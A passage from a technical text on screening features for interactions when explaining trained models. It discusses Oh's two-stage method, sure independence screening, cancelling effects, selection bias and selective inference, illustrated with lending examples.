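Oh's first stage reuses D, the interaction of a feature with all the others, from his labelling method. For feature i and one background case z, it is

$$d_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}, z_i) - f(x_i, z_{-i}) + f(z)$$

Oh averages the absolute value of dᵢ over the background cases and ranks the features by the result. Without the absolute value, positive and negative values could cancel. For example, if a model contains the product x₁x₂, the inputs are independent, and an applicant's x₁ equals the average, then d₁ averages zero even though most of its individual values are not zero.

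The second stage takes each pair among the top 12 and keeps every other feature at the applicant's own value:

$$d_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{-i}, z_i) - f(x_{-j}, z_j) + f(x_{-ij}, z_{ij})$$

Oh keeps the signs when averaging here, so a pair that passed the screen can still score near zero for an applicant who is average in one of the two features.

With 200 features and 100 background cases, the first stage takes about 60,000 runs of the model. Each pair then needs one new run per background case, so testing 66 pairs takes 6,600 runs and testing all 19,900 pairs takes nearly two million.

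The first-stage score measures only interaction. A feature that adds a large amount to the output without interacting with other features ranks near the bottom, so a low rank doesn't mean the feature is unimportant to the decision.

### The scaling test

Oh placed five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, trained random forests and boosted trees, and explained 30 decisions at each size. All ten interacting features reached the top 12 every time, a screening recall of 1.00. The second stage had lower pair recall, the share of the five true pairs that it ranked in its top five.

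| Features | Pair recall, two-stage | Pair recall, TreeSHAP | Seconds, two-stage | Seconds, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 9.0 | not run |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 14.9 | not run |

Oh also computed every pair for up to 50 features, and recall was the same with and without screening, so the second stage caused the misses at those sizes. Screening saves a lot of time at 50 features compared with computing every pair by Oh's method, but little or none compared with other methods. Without this screen, k-SII took 2.4 seconds at 50 features and 10.5 seconds at 100, and TreeSHAP took 17.0 seconds at 200. Both found more of the true pairs than Oh's method at every size Oh tested them on.

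The test was also easy for the screen. The shortlist had twelve places and the test had only ten features, all of them interacting, so the screen could not drop any. If there had been seven separate pairs, or fourteen features, a shortlist of twelve would have lost at least one pair however good the ranking was.

Oh doesn't state whether the inputs in this test were independent. The inputs in his separate eight-feature benchmark were independent, except in one scenario that linked two of them. The perfect recall is therefore not evidence that the screen works with correlated inputs, and a case where the screen fails is easy to construct.

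Suppose part of a lender's model is income multiplied by the gap between stated and verified savings, and the two savings figures agree for nearly everyone. To score income, Oh's first stage replaces either income alone or everything except income. In both cases the two savings figures come from the same person, so the gap and the product are zero, and income gets no interaction score. The second stage could give income and stated savings a high score if the pair reached it, because replacing stated savings alone creates a gap. Missing this interaction does little harm for an honest applicant, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know what happens when someone misstates their savings.

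### When does a screen keep every important feature?

The best-known theory of screening, in Fan and Lv's *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (2008), concerns a simpler score, the size of each feature's correlation with the outcome. The method keeps the d features with the highest scores. These scores describe the world the data came from, although an analyst could study a model instead by replacing the outcome with the model's output.

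A procedure has the sure screening property if the probability of keeping every important feature approaches one as the number of cases n grows. Fan and Lv prove that, for a suitable d below n, correlation screening has this property, with

$$P(\text{all important features kept}) = 1 - O\!\left(\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,n^{1-2\kappa}}{\log n}\right)\right)$$

where C is a positive constant and κ describes how quickly the smallest important coefficient may shrink as n grows. The number of features can be far larger than the number of cases. The proof needs several assumptions:

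- The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise, so there are no interactions unless the analyst adds products as features.
- The features follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a multivariate normal.
- No important coefficient is smaller than a constant times n^(−κ), and no important feature has a correlation with the outcome that vanishes relative to its coefficient.
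- The features are not too strongly correlated as a set. Formally, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix grows no faster than n^τ, with 2κ + τ below 1.

The theorem describes a limit and gives no error rate for a particular dataset. In one of Fan and Lv's simulations, three of 1,000 features each had a coefficient of 5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With 20 cases and a screen that kept 19 features, all three were among them in 20.5% of datasets when the features were independent, and in 8.5% when every pair had a correlation of 0.9. With 70 cases and 69 features kept, those figures rose to 100% and 97%.

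### Effects that cancel

The third assumption excludes a simple kind of model. Let f = X₁ − ρX₂, where X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, f) = \rho - \rho = 0$$

X₂ lowers the output directly, but people with a high X₂ also tend to have a high X₁, which raises it by exactly as much. X₂ is therefore uncorrelated with f, and a screen on correlation with f gives no reason to keep it. At ρ = 0.9, X₁ alone explains only 19% of the variance of f, while the two features together explain all of it. They do not interact, and more data would not help the screen find X₂.

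Fan and Lv's remedy is to screen repeatedly. Their method first screens features by correlation with the outcome and fits a model that selects a few of those that pass. It then subtracts the model's predictions from the outcome and screens the features not yet selected by their correlation with the residuals. It repeats these steps until the combined list of selected features reaches the desired length.

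In the example, the first round picks X₁, whose correlation with f is 0.44. The best prediction of f from X₁ is (1 − ρ²)X₁, which leaves a residual of −ρ(X₂ − ρX₁). X₂ has a correlation of −0.44 with this residual, so the second round finds X₂ as easily as the first found X₁.

Fan and Lv tested a larger version of this problem, in which one of four important features had the largest coefficient but no correlation with the outcome. With 1,000 features, the simple screen never kept all four in 200 datasets at any of three sample sizes, while the iterative screen always did. With only 100 features and 70 cases, the simple screen succeeded 74% of the time, but it kept 69 of the 100 features, so much of its success was due to luck. Fan and Lv did not prove a guarantee for the iterative version or settle how far it relaxes the assumptions. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) extends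 both versions beyond linear models.

For some questions about the world, dropping a feature like X₂ is an advantage. In *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures*, Wu and Viallon (2026) consider researchers who want to know which molecules in the body a habit such as drinking affects. Suppose drinking raises molecule A, and molecule B raises A too. B is independent of drinking, but it helps to predict drinking once we know A. This is the same collider bias as in the earlier hospital instruments example. A regression on all molecules would select B, whereas a screen that tests one molecule at a time would drop it.

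In Wu and Viallon's worked example of 19 molecules, a regression without screening would eventually select 11, but an exposure such as drinking affects only five of those 11. With screening, the regression would select only those five. In their simulations, regression with screening selected fewer unaffected molecules but also missed more of the affected ones, and the resulting signature predicted the exposure less well. Their proof assumes that the exposure affects the molecules and not the reverse, that the analyst has measured all common causes of the two, and that no effects cancel exactly.

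Someone explaining a deployed model can't use this defence. If the model subtracts 0.9X₂ in every prediction, an explanation that omits X₂ is wrong.

### Features that matter only in combination

When the output is the exclusive-or of two fair, independent bits, each bit is statistically independent of the output. No score that compares one feature at a time with the output can distinguish either bit from noise, and with 200 features the chance that both bits reach the top 12 is at most about 1 in 300. The iterative screen doesn't help, because after the analyst has accounted for one bit, the residual is still unrelated to the other.

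Oh's screen finds features that interact through exclusive-or if the model has learned the interaction. At the input (1, 0), dᵢ is 2 for one of the four kinds of background case and 0 for the other three, so each bit scores 0.5. A feature that only adds to the output scores 0.

Some one-at-a-time screens are better at finding interactions. For example, if Y = X₁X₂, where both inputs are independent standard normals, X₁ has no correlation with Y, but X₁² has a correlation of 0.5 with Y². Squaring doesn't help with exclusive-or, because the square of a bit is the bit itself. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (2016) proves sure screening for both interactions and single effects, but it assumes that each interacting feature has at least a minimum association with the outcome when considered alone. *Interaction pursuit in high-dimensional multi-response regression via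 distance correlation* (2016) uses distance correlation, which can detect nonlinear relationships, and makes a similar assumption.

Another common approach is to look for interactions only among features that have effects of their own. In the credit model, this would find the joint penalty, since low income and a missed payment each lower the score on their own. *Aggregated Sure Independence Screening for Variable Selection with Interaction Structures* (2024) distinguishes cases where both features in an interacting pair must have their own effects, at least one must, or neither needs to. If 12 of 200 features pass the screen, requiring both to have their own effects leaves 66 pairs to examine. Requiring only one leaves 2,322, because each of the 12 could interact with any other feature. Without either requirement, all 19,900 pairs remain.

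Perfect balance is rare, so a screen may still detect one feature of an exclusive-or pair. If the second bit is 1 in 60% of cases instead of half, the first bit has a correlation of −0.2 with the output, which might be enough for it to pass. But as long as the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the second still has no correlation with the output, so a search that requires both features to pass would miss the pair. A search that requires only one would find it if the first bit passed, so testing the 2,322 pairs this rule allows is a sensible compromise when the analyst can test that many.

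Screening pairs of features instead of single features avoids the assumption. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) fits a small regression of the outcome on each pair of features and their product, and keeps the pairs whose product contributes enough. Exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so this regression can detect it through the product term. All 19,900 pairs still need a regression, but each regression has only a few coefficients. *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Data with Interaction Effects* (2018) also ranks pairs.

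*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) instead trains models on many small subsets of the features and cases, and measures how much worse the predictions get when each feature is left out. The paper proves that this method can find two features that act only through their interaction, if the interaction is strong enough. It must be stronger than a single feature's effect would need to be, because leaving out one feature of the pair worsens predictions only in subsets that also contain the other.

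Pair screens have the same problem with larger combinations. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) defines a pair's interaction from the average prediction when the two features are fixed at chosen values and the rest vary as in the data. Here that average is always one half, so no pair appears to interact. Oh's second stage detects the pair because it holds the third bit at its actual value, which makes the output the exclusive-or of the other two bits, or its opposite.

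### Near-copies

Near-copies of a strong feature cause opposite errors in different screens. Suppose a lender has twelve measures of income, each correlated at 0.9 with the outcome and with one another. A thirteenth feature is independent of the income measures and correlated at 0.2 with the outcome.

Screening by correlation fills all twelve places with measures of income and drops the thirteenth feature, even though that feature is the only one that adds much once we know a few of the income measures.

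A leave-one-out screen does the reverse. In the best linear model, the twelve measures together explain 89% of the outcome's variance. Removing any one of them and refitting the model loses less than 0.1%, because the other eleven make up for it, while removing the thirteenth feature loses 4%. An analyst who keeps only features whose removal loses at least 1% will therefore keep the thirteenth and drop all twelve measures, even though the model can't make up for losing all twelve at once.

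Permutation importance also shrinks here, but for a different reason, which is that the best model relies partly on each of the twelve measures, so shuffling one has little effect. If the outcome's variance is 1, shuffling a measure of income raises squared error by 0.014, compared with 0.08 for the thirteenth feature. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that a feature's permutation importance falls towards zero faster as the number of correlated features grows, and that independent features can rank higher than correlated ones even when they are less informative.

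This happens with real data too. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a random forest on the breast cancer dataset. The forest classifies about 97% of test cases correctly, yet no feature has high permutation importance, so a screen with a threshold could discard every feature.

In other fitted models, permutation makes correlated features look too important. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, attributes this to the unrealistic combinations of feature values that shuffling creates, and notes that analysts commonly use the method for screening. In their simulations with small samples, two correlated features wrongly ranked above others. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023)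 proves for linear models that an irrelevant feature correlated with relevant ones can keep a non-zero importance however many test cases there are. The score may be right about how much the fitted model relies on that feature. More test data measures that reliance more precisely, but it doesn't correct the model's mistake.

The results of Oh's method also depend on which inputs the model uses. When one input was a near-copy of another, his boosted models relied mainly on one of the two, and he labelled the near-copy inactive in 72% of cases. Dropping the near-copy is correct for that model, but a retrained model might use it instead.

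### Choosing the cutoff

A list must be at least as long as the number of features to find, and *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) states this explicitly for correlation screening. The analyst rarely knows that number. Fan and Lv suggest a length of n − 1 or n/log n, where n is the number of cases. With 200 cases, the second rule gives 37. They describe n/log n as safe in two simulations with independent features, but their examples of safe lengths are longer than the rule gives: 50 instead of 37, and about 500 instead of 119.

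These rules exist because a linear regression can't estimate more coefficients than it has cases. But an analyst explaining a trained model can run it as often as the budget allows, so the main limit is computing time. Doubling the list from 12 features to 24 raises the number of pairs from 66 to 276. Oh needed 41 seconds per decision to examine all pairs of 50 features, which is slow for a million routine refusals but trivial for one disputed refusal.

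The cutoff can be chosen from the scores. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* places it at the largest gap between neighbouring scores on a logarithmic scale. If five pairs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.04, the largest gap comes after the third, so the rule keeps three pairs. One version of the rule can also keep nothing, whereas a fixed top 12 always returns twelve features, even for a model with no interactions.

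A method can keep the right number of features and still choose the wrong ones. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, generated data with a known number of relevant features and kept that many. They compared average SHAP scores with two other global Shapley methods: SAGE, which measures contributions to accuracy, and Shapley effects, which measure contributions to the output. For boosted trees with 100 cases of the rarer class per feature, each of the three methods almost never found the correct set. With 200 cases per feature, SAGE and Shapley effects usually found it, but SHAP still rarely did. The models separated the two classes perfectly in both settings, so good predictions are not evidence that a method chose the right features.

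Wallsberger and colleagues used only four synthetic datasets. They judged each list by whether it included the features that generated the data, so SHAP may have described what the models used more accurately than this test suggests. Even so, anyone screening for real features should allow more places on the list than the number they expect to find, and check whether the conclusions change with a longer list.

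### Checking dropped features and screening by group

Oh's formula for a pair also works for two groups of features. Let K be the 12 features on the list and R the 188 that the screen dropped. For each background case, compute

$$d_{KR} = f(x) - f(z_K, x_R) - f(x_K, z_R) + f(z)$$

If the model has no interaction between a listed feature and a dropped one, this value is zero for every background case. A large value means the cutoff has separated features that interact. The check takes only a few hundred model runs.

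It doesn't detect interactions between two dropped features. To find these, the analyst can keep the 12 listed features at their actual values, randomly divide the other 188 into halves and apply the same formula to the halves. Each division separates a given pair about half the time, so the chance that ten divisions never separate it is about 1 in 1,000. With 100 background cases, ten divisions take about 3,000 runs, while testing every pair of dropped features individually would take more than 1.7 million. If a division gives a large value, the analyst can halve the groups again to narrow down the source.

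Neither check is conclusive, because interactions can cancel each other and replacing many features at once can produce unrealistic applicants. Oh also found that random forests contain small spurious interactions between features whose effects should only add up. These accumulate over large groups, so the analyst needs to decide how large a value is worth pursuing.

The first stage can also screen groups of features instead of single features. Fan and Lv suggest dividing the features into groups of, say, five and keeping the best groups, which gives features that matter jointly a better chance of being kept. But if the groups are random, the two bits of an exclusive-or among 200 features are in the same group only 2% of the time. Testing the groups against each other with the formula above works better, because it can detect an exclusive-or whose bits are in different groups, and forty groups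 of five form only 780 pairs.

Features that are near-copies of each other should be grouped by correlation. scikit-learn's example clusters the features by their rank correlations and keeps one from each cluster. A forest retrained on the selected features still reaches an accuracy of 0.97. This is a good way to build a smaller model, but the original forest may rely on features that the analyst removed. To explain the original, it is better to keep all the features and give each cluster a single place on the list. The twelve measures of income would then take one place and leave eleven for other features.

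The analyst must still choose how to score a cluster. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) compares shuffling a whole group of features with retraining the model without it. It recommends shuffling when the groups are nearly uncorrelated with each other, because shuffling takes less computation, and suggests retraining may be better when they are correlated. Like LOCO, retraining doesn't show which features the deployed model used, which is a drawback when explaining a refusal.

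## How does testing features on the data that selected them mislead?

Once a screen has produced a shortlist of features, testing whether they matter with a significance test on the same cases is biased, because a feature can get onto the list just by chance in those cases.

Suppose a lender considers 50 new features, none of which is related to repayment. An analyst estimates each feature's importance from a limited number of past loans, so the estimates contain random error. Assume the errors are independent and normal, with a standard error of 1. The true importance of every feature is zero, but the largest of the 50 estimates will be 2.25 on average. A feature passes a one-sided 5% test if its estimate exceeds 1.645. A single feature chosen in advance has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and on average 2.5 of them pass.

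Correlation between estimates makes false positives occur on fewer occasions but in larger groups, which makes them more convincing. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, the chance that any feature passes falls to about one in six. The average number that pass is still 2.5, so when any pass, an average of about 15 do. They look like 15 separate pieces of evidence but mostly reflect the same chance error.

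Selection also exaggerates the importance of features that do matter. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 40 cases in which one feature had a true coefficient of 0.05 and seven others had no effect. They used stepwise regression, which adds and removes features according to their p-values. When it kept the feature with the real effect, the estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. With 40 cases, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.16, so the feature passes the entry test only if its estimate is above about 0.23 or below −0.23. The average is below 0.23 because roughly a quarter of the estimates that pass have the wrong sign.

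In another simulation, with 20 irrelevant features, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected features contained the true value of zero only 41.9% of the time. Lukacs and colleagues also tried averaging each coefficient over all possible models. They gave more weight to models with better support from the data and counted the coefficient as zero in models that omit the feature. With averaging, the intervals contained zero about 95% of the time, but this required fitting more than a million models to each dataset. For real research, they recommend averaging over a smaller set of plausible models chosen in advance.

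### Screening and refitting on pure noise

The best-known demonstration is a 1983 simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He generated 100 cases with 50 features and an outcome, all of them independent random numbers. He fitted a regression on all 50 features, used the results to select some of them, and fitted a second regression on the selected features using the same 100 cases.

Freedman ran this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times, keeping the features whose p-values were below 0.25, with these average results:

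| | All 50 features | Features that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The F-test checks whether the features together explain more variance than the same number of irrelevant features would. It works properly in the first regression. Fifty irrelevant features explain about half the variance of 100 cases by chance, so an R² of 0.50 is unremarkable, and the average p-value is 0.50.

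About 12 or 13 features pass the screen. The same number of features chosen in advance would explain about an eighth of the variance. These explain 31% because they are the best of 50, but the second F-test doesn't account for the features that the analyst tried and dropped. The average p-value of 0.011 therefore looks like good evidence of a relationship that doesn't exist.

Selecting features by SHAP score can cause the same error. A flexible model trained on these 100 cases would learn some of the accidental patterns, and the features in those patterns would tend to get the highest SHAP scores. Regressing the outcome on these features in the same cases would then appear to confirm that these features matter.

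### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Measuring accuracy on held-out cases still gives a biased result if the analyst first used all the cases to choose the features. This applies to cross-validation, in which the analyst sets aside some cases, trains a model on the rest and tests it on those set aside, repeating this until every case has been tested.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this bias in two published cancer datasets. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples of two types of leukaemia. Earlier researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify such samples almost perfectly.

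They selected genes one at a time for a linear classifier, and compared the error from cross-validation after selection with the error when they repeated the selection inside every round:

| Dataset | Error when all samples choose the genes | Error when selection is repeated in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% with three genes | about 15% with more than seven genes |
| Leukaemia | 0% with three genes | about 5% |

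The genes carried real information, but selection had made the classifiers look much better than they were. Even the corrected error rates may be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan saved computing time by first using all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes. They acknowledge that this adds a small bias.

They checked the correction with a different classifier, a support vector machine. They repeatedly split the colon data into halves of 31 samples and used only one half to select genes and train the classifier. Its error on the other half was above 15% however many genes they kept, and cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in each fold estimated nearly the same error.

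Choosing which samples to keep can also hide the problem. Some of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six of them, the estimated bias nearly disappeared. They did not find this reassuring, because any classifier will do well once the hard samples are removed.

The mistake was common. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* cites nine publications whose results still contained this bias.

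### Testing after selection

The simplest remedy is to split the sample, choosing features on one half of the cases and testing them on the other. A feature that looked relevant by chance in the first half has no advantage in the second, so an irrelevant one passes a 5% test there only 5% of the time. This works for any selection method, even picking features by eye from a chart, as long as the analyst doesn't look at the second half before testing. However, halving the number of cases makes standard errors about 41% larger, and the result depends on how the cases were divided. An analyst who tries several divisions and reports the best one is selecting again. If 12 features reach the second half, the chance that at least one irrelevant feature passes can still be as high as 46%, so the analyst also needs to correct for the number of tests.

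Selective inference uses all the cases both to select features and to test them, and corrects the p-value for the selection. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) uses an extreme case to show why the correction is necessary. If an analyst tests a single irrelevant feature and reports that same test as a finding only when the result is significant, every reported finding is a false positive.

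The correction is to compare the estimate only with other estimates that would have led to the same selection. In the lending example, suppose the analyst reports a feature only if its estimate z exceeds 1.645. The corrected p-value is

$$p = \frac{P(Z \ge z)}{P(Z \ge 1.645)}$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. An estimate of 2 has an ordinary p-value of 0.023, but the corrected value is 0.023/0.05 = 0.46. If a feature is irrelevant, nearly half the estimates that pass the screen will be at least this large. An estimate needs to reach 2.81 for the corrected p-value to fall to 0.05.

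If the analyst instead reports the largest of the 50 estimates, that estimate was selected because it exceeded the second largest, so the second largest replaces 1.645 in the formula. When the features are irrelevant, typical values are 2.25 for the largest estimate and 1.85 for the second largest, which give a corrected p-value of 0.38.

The selection rule has to be known exactly. This is possible for a lasso regression with a fixed penalty, because the outcomes that lead to a given selection satisfy a known list of linear inequalities. But if the analyst also looked at a few plots and dropped a feature that seemed odd, no formula describes how the features were selected. The calculation also assumes a particular distribution for the errors, usually a normal one. And when a feature barely passes selection, its confidence interval can be very wide.

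The table compares these methods in the lending example. A feature is "confirmed" if it passes every test the method requires, each at the 5% level before any correction. The table also includes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

| Method | Chance of confirming an irrelevant feature | Chance of confirming a feature with a true importance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
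| One uncorrected test | 5% | 91% |
| Bonferroni correction for 50 tests | 0.1% | 46% |
| Sample splitting, with a test in each half | 0.25% | 47% |
| Selective inference after a 5% screen | 0.25% | 58% |

Selective inference does better than splitting here at the same rate of false positives. Unlike Bonferroni, neither method keeps the chance of at least one false positive among the 50 features below 5%. With independent estimates, that chance is about 12% for both.

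An analyst can also screen on something that carries no information about the later test. Bourgon and colleagues developed this idea, called independent filtering, for gene studies. To find measurements that differ between borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted, an analyst could first drop the measurements that vary least across all borrowers, without looking at who defaulted. If a measurement is normally distributed and unrelated to default, its overall variance is statistically independent of the t statistic that compares the two groups, so passing the screen doesn't make a false positive more likely.

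If 12 of the 50 features remain, the Bonferroni correction covers only 12 tests, and the chance of confirming the feature in the table rises from 46% to 64%, provided that feature survives the screen. A record of bankruptcy varies little because few applicants have one, so the screen might drop it even if it is an excellent predictor. Ranking features by SHAP scores is not independent filtering if the model learned from the same outcomes used in the test.

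### What is random when the model is fixed?

A p-value measures how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so it is meaningful only if something varies by chance. In Freedman's simulation, the data varied. With a trained model, what could vary is less obvious.

In some cases nothing does. The refused applicant's score of −17.5 for low income came from a known model, four known kinds of background case and both possible orders of the features. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get −17.5, so a p-value for it would be meaningless. In practice, chance can enter in several ways:

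- *The calculation.* Shapley values estimated from random samples differ slightly from run to run, and more computing time reduces the difference.
- *The background data.* The background cases may themselves be a sample from a larger population. More computing doesn't reduce this error, but more background cases do.
- *The cases explained.* A global score is an average over a limited number of decisions, and other decisions would give a different average.
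- *The training run.* Retraining can produce a different model, which matters for claims about the world or a training procedure.

A test that covers one of these sources may ignore the others. An analyst could estimate a model's SHAP scores with negligible calculation error and still find that the scores rank the features differently after retraining the model.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, measure how much feature scores vary when the model is refitted on resampled cases. They simulated 600 cases with 1,000 features, of which only ten were related to the outcome, and trained a boosted-tree model. With a single split into training and test data, five of the ten were among the top 12 features by SHAP score according to their table, or four according to their text. The most informative of the ten scored zero. They then refitted the model on 1,000 random resamples of the cases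 and ranked features higher if the model used them often and their SHAP values were large and varied little between refits. This put eight of the ten in the top 12. Using only ten refits also put eight there.

The zero from the single run may have correctly described that model, which could have made its predictions without the feature. It was wrong only as a finding about the simulated world. Xiang and colleagues also allow a screen before the resampling starts. If that screen uses the outcomes of all the cases, it will bias every refit, just as a similar screen biased the cross-validation of the cancer classifiers.

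### Testing the top of a ranking

People often care more about which features rank highest than about the exact scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, apply selective inference to these rankings. Their tests treat the model as fixed and cover error from the calculation or from the limited number of cases behind a global score.

The simplest test is whether the top feature really belongs first. If all scores have the same standard error s, their general formula reduces to a comparison with the runner-up:

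$$p = 2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)\right]$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Without the 2, this would be an ordinary one-sided test of whether the first score is higher than the second. The 2 corrects for using the same data to decide which feature to put first.

If the top two scores are 10 and 8, each with a standard error of 1, then p = 0.16 and the order is uncertain. If the error comes from sampling feature orders, the analyst can halve the standard errors by sampling four times as many orders. If the scores stay the same, p then falls to 0.005.

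To verify more of the ranking, Goldwasser and Hooker test the first place, then the second, and so on, stopping when one fails. If each test uses the 5% level, the probability that all the verified places are correct is at least 95%. Another version checks a set of K features, regardless of their order, by comparing every feature in the set with every feature outside it. Neither version needs the correction for all pairs of features that an earlier method made. With 50 features, there are 1,225 pairs.

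An analyst who keeps sampling and retesting until the usual test succeeds is more likely to get a significant result by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore propose two sampling algorithms. One uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks, and the other calculates how many more samples it needs to separate features whose order is unclear.

These tests could show whether a shortlist of 12 contains the features with the 12 highest true scores, but not whether the score was a sensible way to choose them. They also don't show that a feature's importance is large, or even above zero.

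The theory assumes that the estimated scores are independent, normal and unbiased, with known variances. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge that a common way of computing SHAP values produces correlated estimates, but report that their tests were still valid and somewhat cautious in experiments. They also allow absolute values, but taking the absolute value of an estimate near zero biases it upward. In the earlier guarantor example, the guarantor's Shapley value was zero because its contributions of +5 and −5 cancelled. An estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.5, and its absolute value averages about 0.4. Averaging over thousands of similar applicants would still give about 0.4, because absolute errors don't cancel. This bias matters little for features with scores far from zero, but it can change the order of the weaker ones.

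### The φ-test

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-test*, combine SHAP screening with selective inference to produce a table like those in ordinary regression, with a coefficient, a p-value and a confidence interval for each selected feature. The method has three stages:

1. Rank the features by the average size of their SHAP scores and keep the top M.
2. Fit a linear regression to the model's outputs using those features, and let a method such as the lasso select some of them. This regression is called a surrogate because it stands in for the original model.
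3. Test each selected feature's coefficient in the surrogate, correcting for the selection in stage 2.

The correction in stage 3 works like the one for a single feature above. It holds fixed the part of the data that is unrelated to the coefficient, then finds how far the coefficient's estimate T could move without changing the selection. This gives a range from a to b, and the p-value comes from

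$$T \mid \text{selection} \sim N(\theta,\tau^2)\ \text{truncated to } [a,b]$$

where θ is the true coefficient and τ is the standard error of T.

One of their examples is a boosted-tree model that predicts carbon monoxide levels from other air-quality measurements. The surrogate selected five features:

| Feature | Average size of SHAP score | Surrogate coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0.449 | 0.0628 | below 0.0001 |
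| Nitrogen oxides (NOx) | 0.172 | 0.0060 | below 0.0001 |
| Carbon monoxide sensor | 0.093 | 0.0008 | below 0.0001 |
| Non-methane hydrocarbons | 0.082 | 0.0012 | below 0.0001 |
| Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) | 0.060 | 0.0014 | 0.12 |
| All unselected features together | 0.471 | none | none |

NO₂ was selected, but its confidence interval (−0.0004 to 0.0032) includes zero. Kim and colleagues present this as an example of separating well-supported features from borderline ones.

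The model does use NO₂, because a feature that no tree uses gets a SHAP score of exactly zero, and NO₂ scored 0.060. The p-value tests only the coefficient in the surrogate, not whether the model uses NO₂, and it depends on the number of cases. With four times as many cases and the same estimate, it would be about 0.002, though the model would be the same. The unselected features, shown in the last row of the table, together account for 35% of the total SHAP score, more than any single selected feature.

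To get these p-values, Kim and colleagues split the training data, used one half for screening and selection, and ran ordinary t-tests on the other. They call this a conservative special case of their method, but the results are not evidence that the truncated-normal correction works, because the experiments did not use it.

The experiments also did not test features known to be irrelevant. They used four standard benchmark datasets, on concrete strength, air quality, building energy and the movement of a robot arm. They measured how well the selected features predicted the target, how many there were and how consistent the selection was, but not how often the method classified an irrelevant feature as significant.

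Adding columns of random numbers would be a natural test, though the correct result would depend on whether the analyst was asking about the model or the world. Kim and colleagues trained the model on both halves of the training data, so if a random column happened to correlate with the outcome, the model might learn to use it. The analyst would then select the column on the first half and confirm it on the second. The finding would describe the model correctly, even though the column had no real relation to the outcome. Testing on cases the model had never seen would show whether it still responded to the column, but to test the column's relation to the world, the analyst would need the actual outcomes for those cases.

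The comparison with other methods also shows how much the selection of features depends on the hypothesis tested. One method tested whether the average size of a feature's SHAP scores was above zero. This is true of any feature the model uses, and the method selected all 12 features in the air-quality data. Another tested whether the average signed score differed from zero. In a model that only adds up its inputs, positive and negative scores cancel exactly over the background data, even for the most important feature. This second method often selected one feature or none.

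### Noise around a deterministic output

The formal guarantee of the φ-test assumes that the model's output is a linear function of the screened features plus normally distributed random noise. But a trained model of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. The difference between its output and the surrogate's comes from nonlinearity in the model and the effects of any features left out, not from random noise.

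The theory treats the model and cases as fixed and only the outputs as random, but a fixed model with fixed cases gives fixed outputs. Kim and colleagues also argue that stage 3 doesn't need to correct for the SHAP screen, because the screen depends only on the fixed model and cases. But the SHAP scores for each case add up to the difference between its output and the average output, so if the outputs varied, at least some of the scores would too.

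Treating the cases as a random sample instead would make the surrogate's coefficients uncertain, but ordinary t-tests can still go wrong because the errors are not random noise. Take the model f = X², where X is standard normal. The best straight line has a slope of zero, but its errors are largest where X is far from zero, and these cases affect the slope most. In large samples, the slope's standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times what the usual formula gives, so a t-test at the 5% level would reject the true slope of zero about 38% of the time. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because the same thing happens in the second half. Standard errors that allow the size of the errors to vary would fix the test, but a correct result of "no slope" would still be a poor description of a model whose output depends entirely on X.

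The exclusive-or of two fair, independent bits shows the same limitation even when the t-test works properly. The best linear surrogate outputs 0.5 for every input, so both coefficients are zero. Its errors are always 0.5 in size, so in large samples an ordinary t-test of each bit is significant about 5% of the time, as it should be. Each bit has a mean absolute SHAP score of 0.25 and would pass the screen, but usually neither would be significant in the regression.

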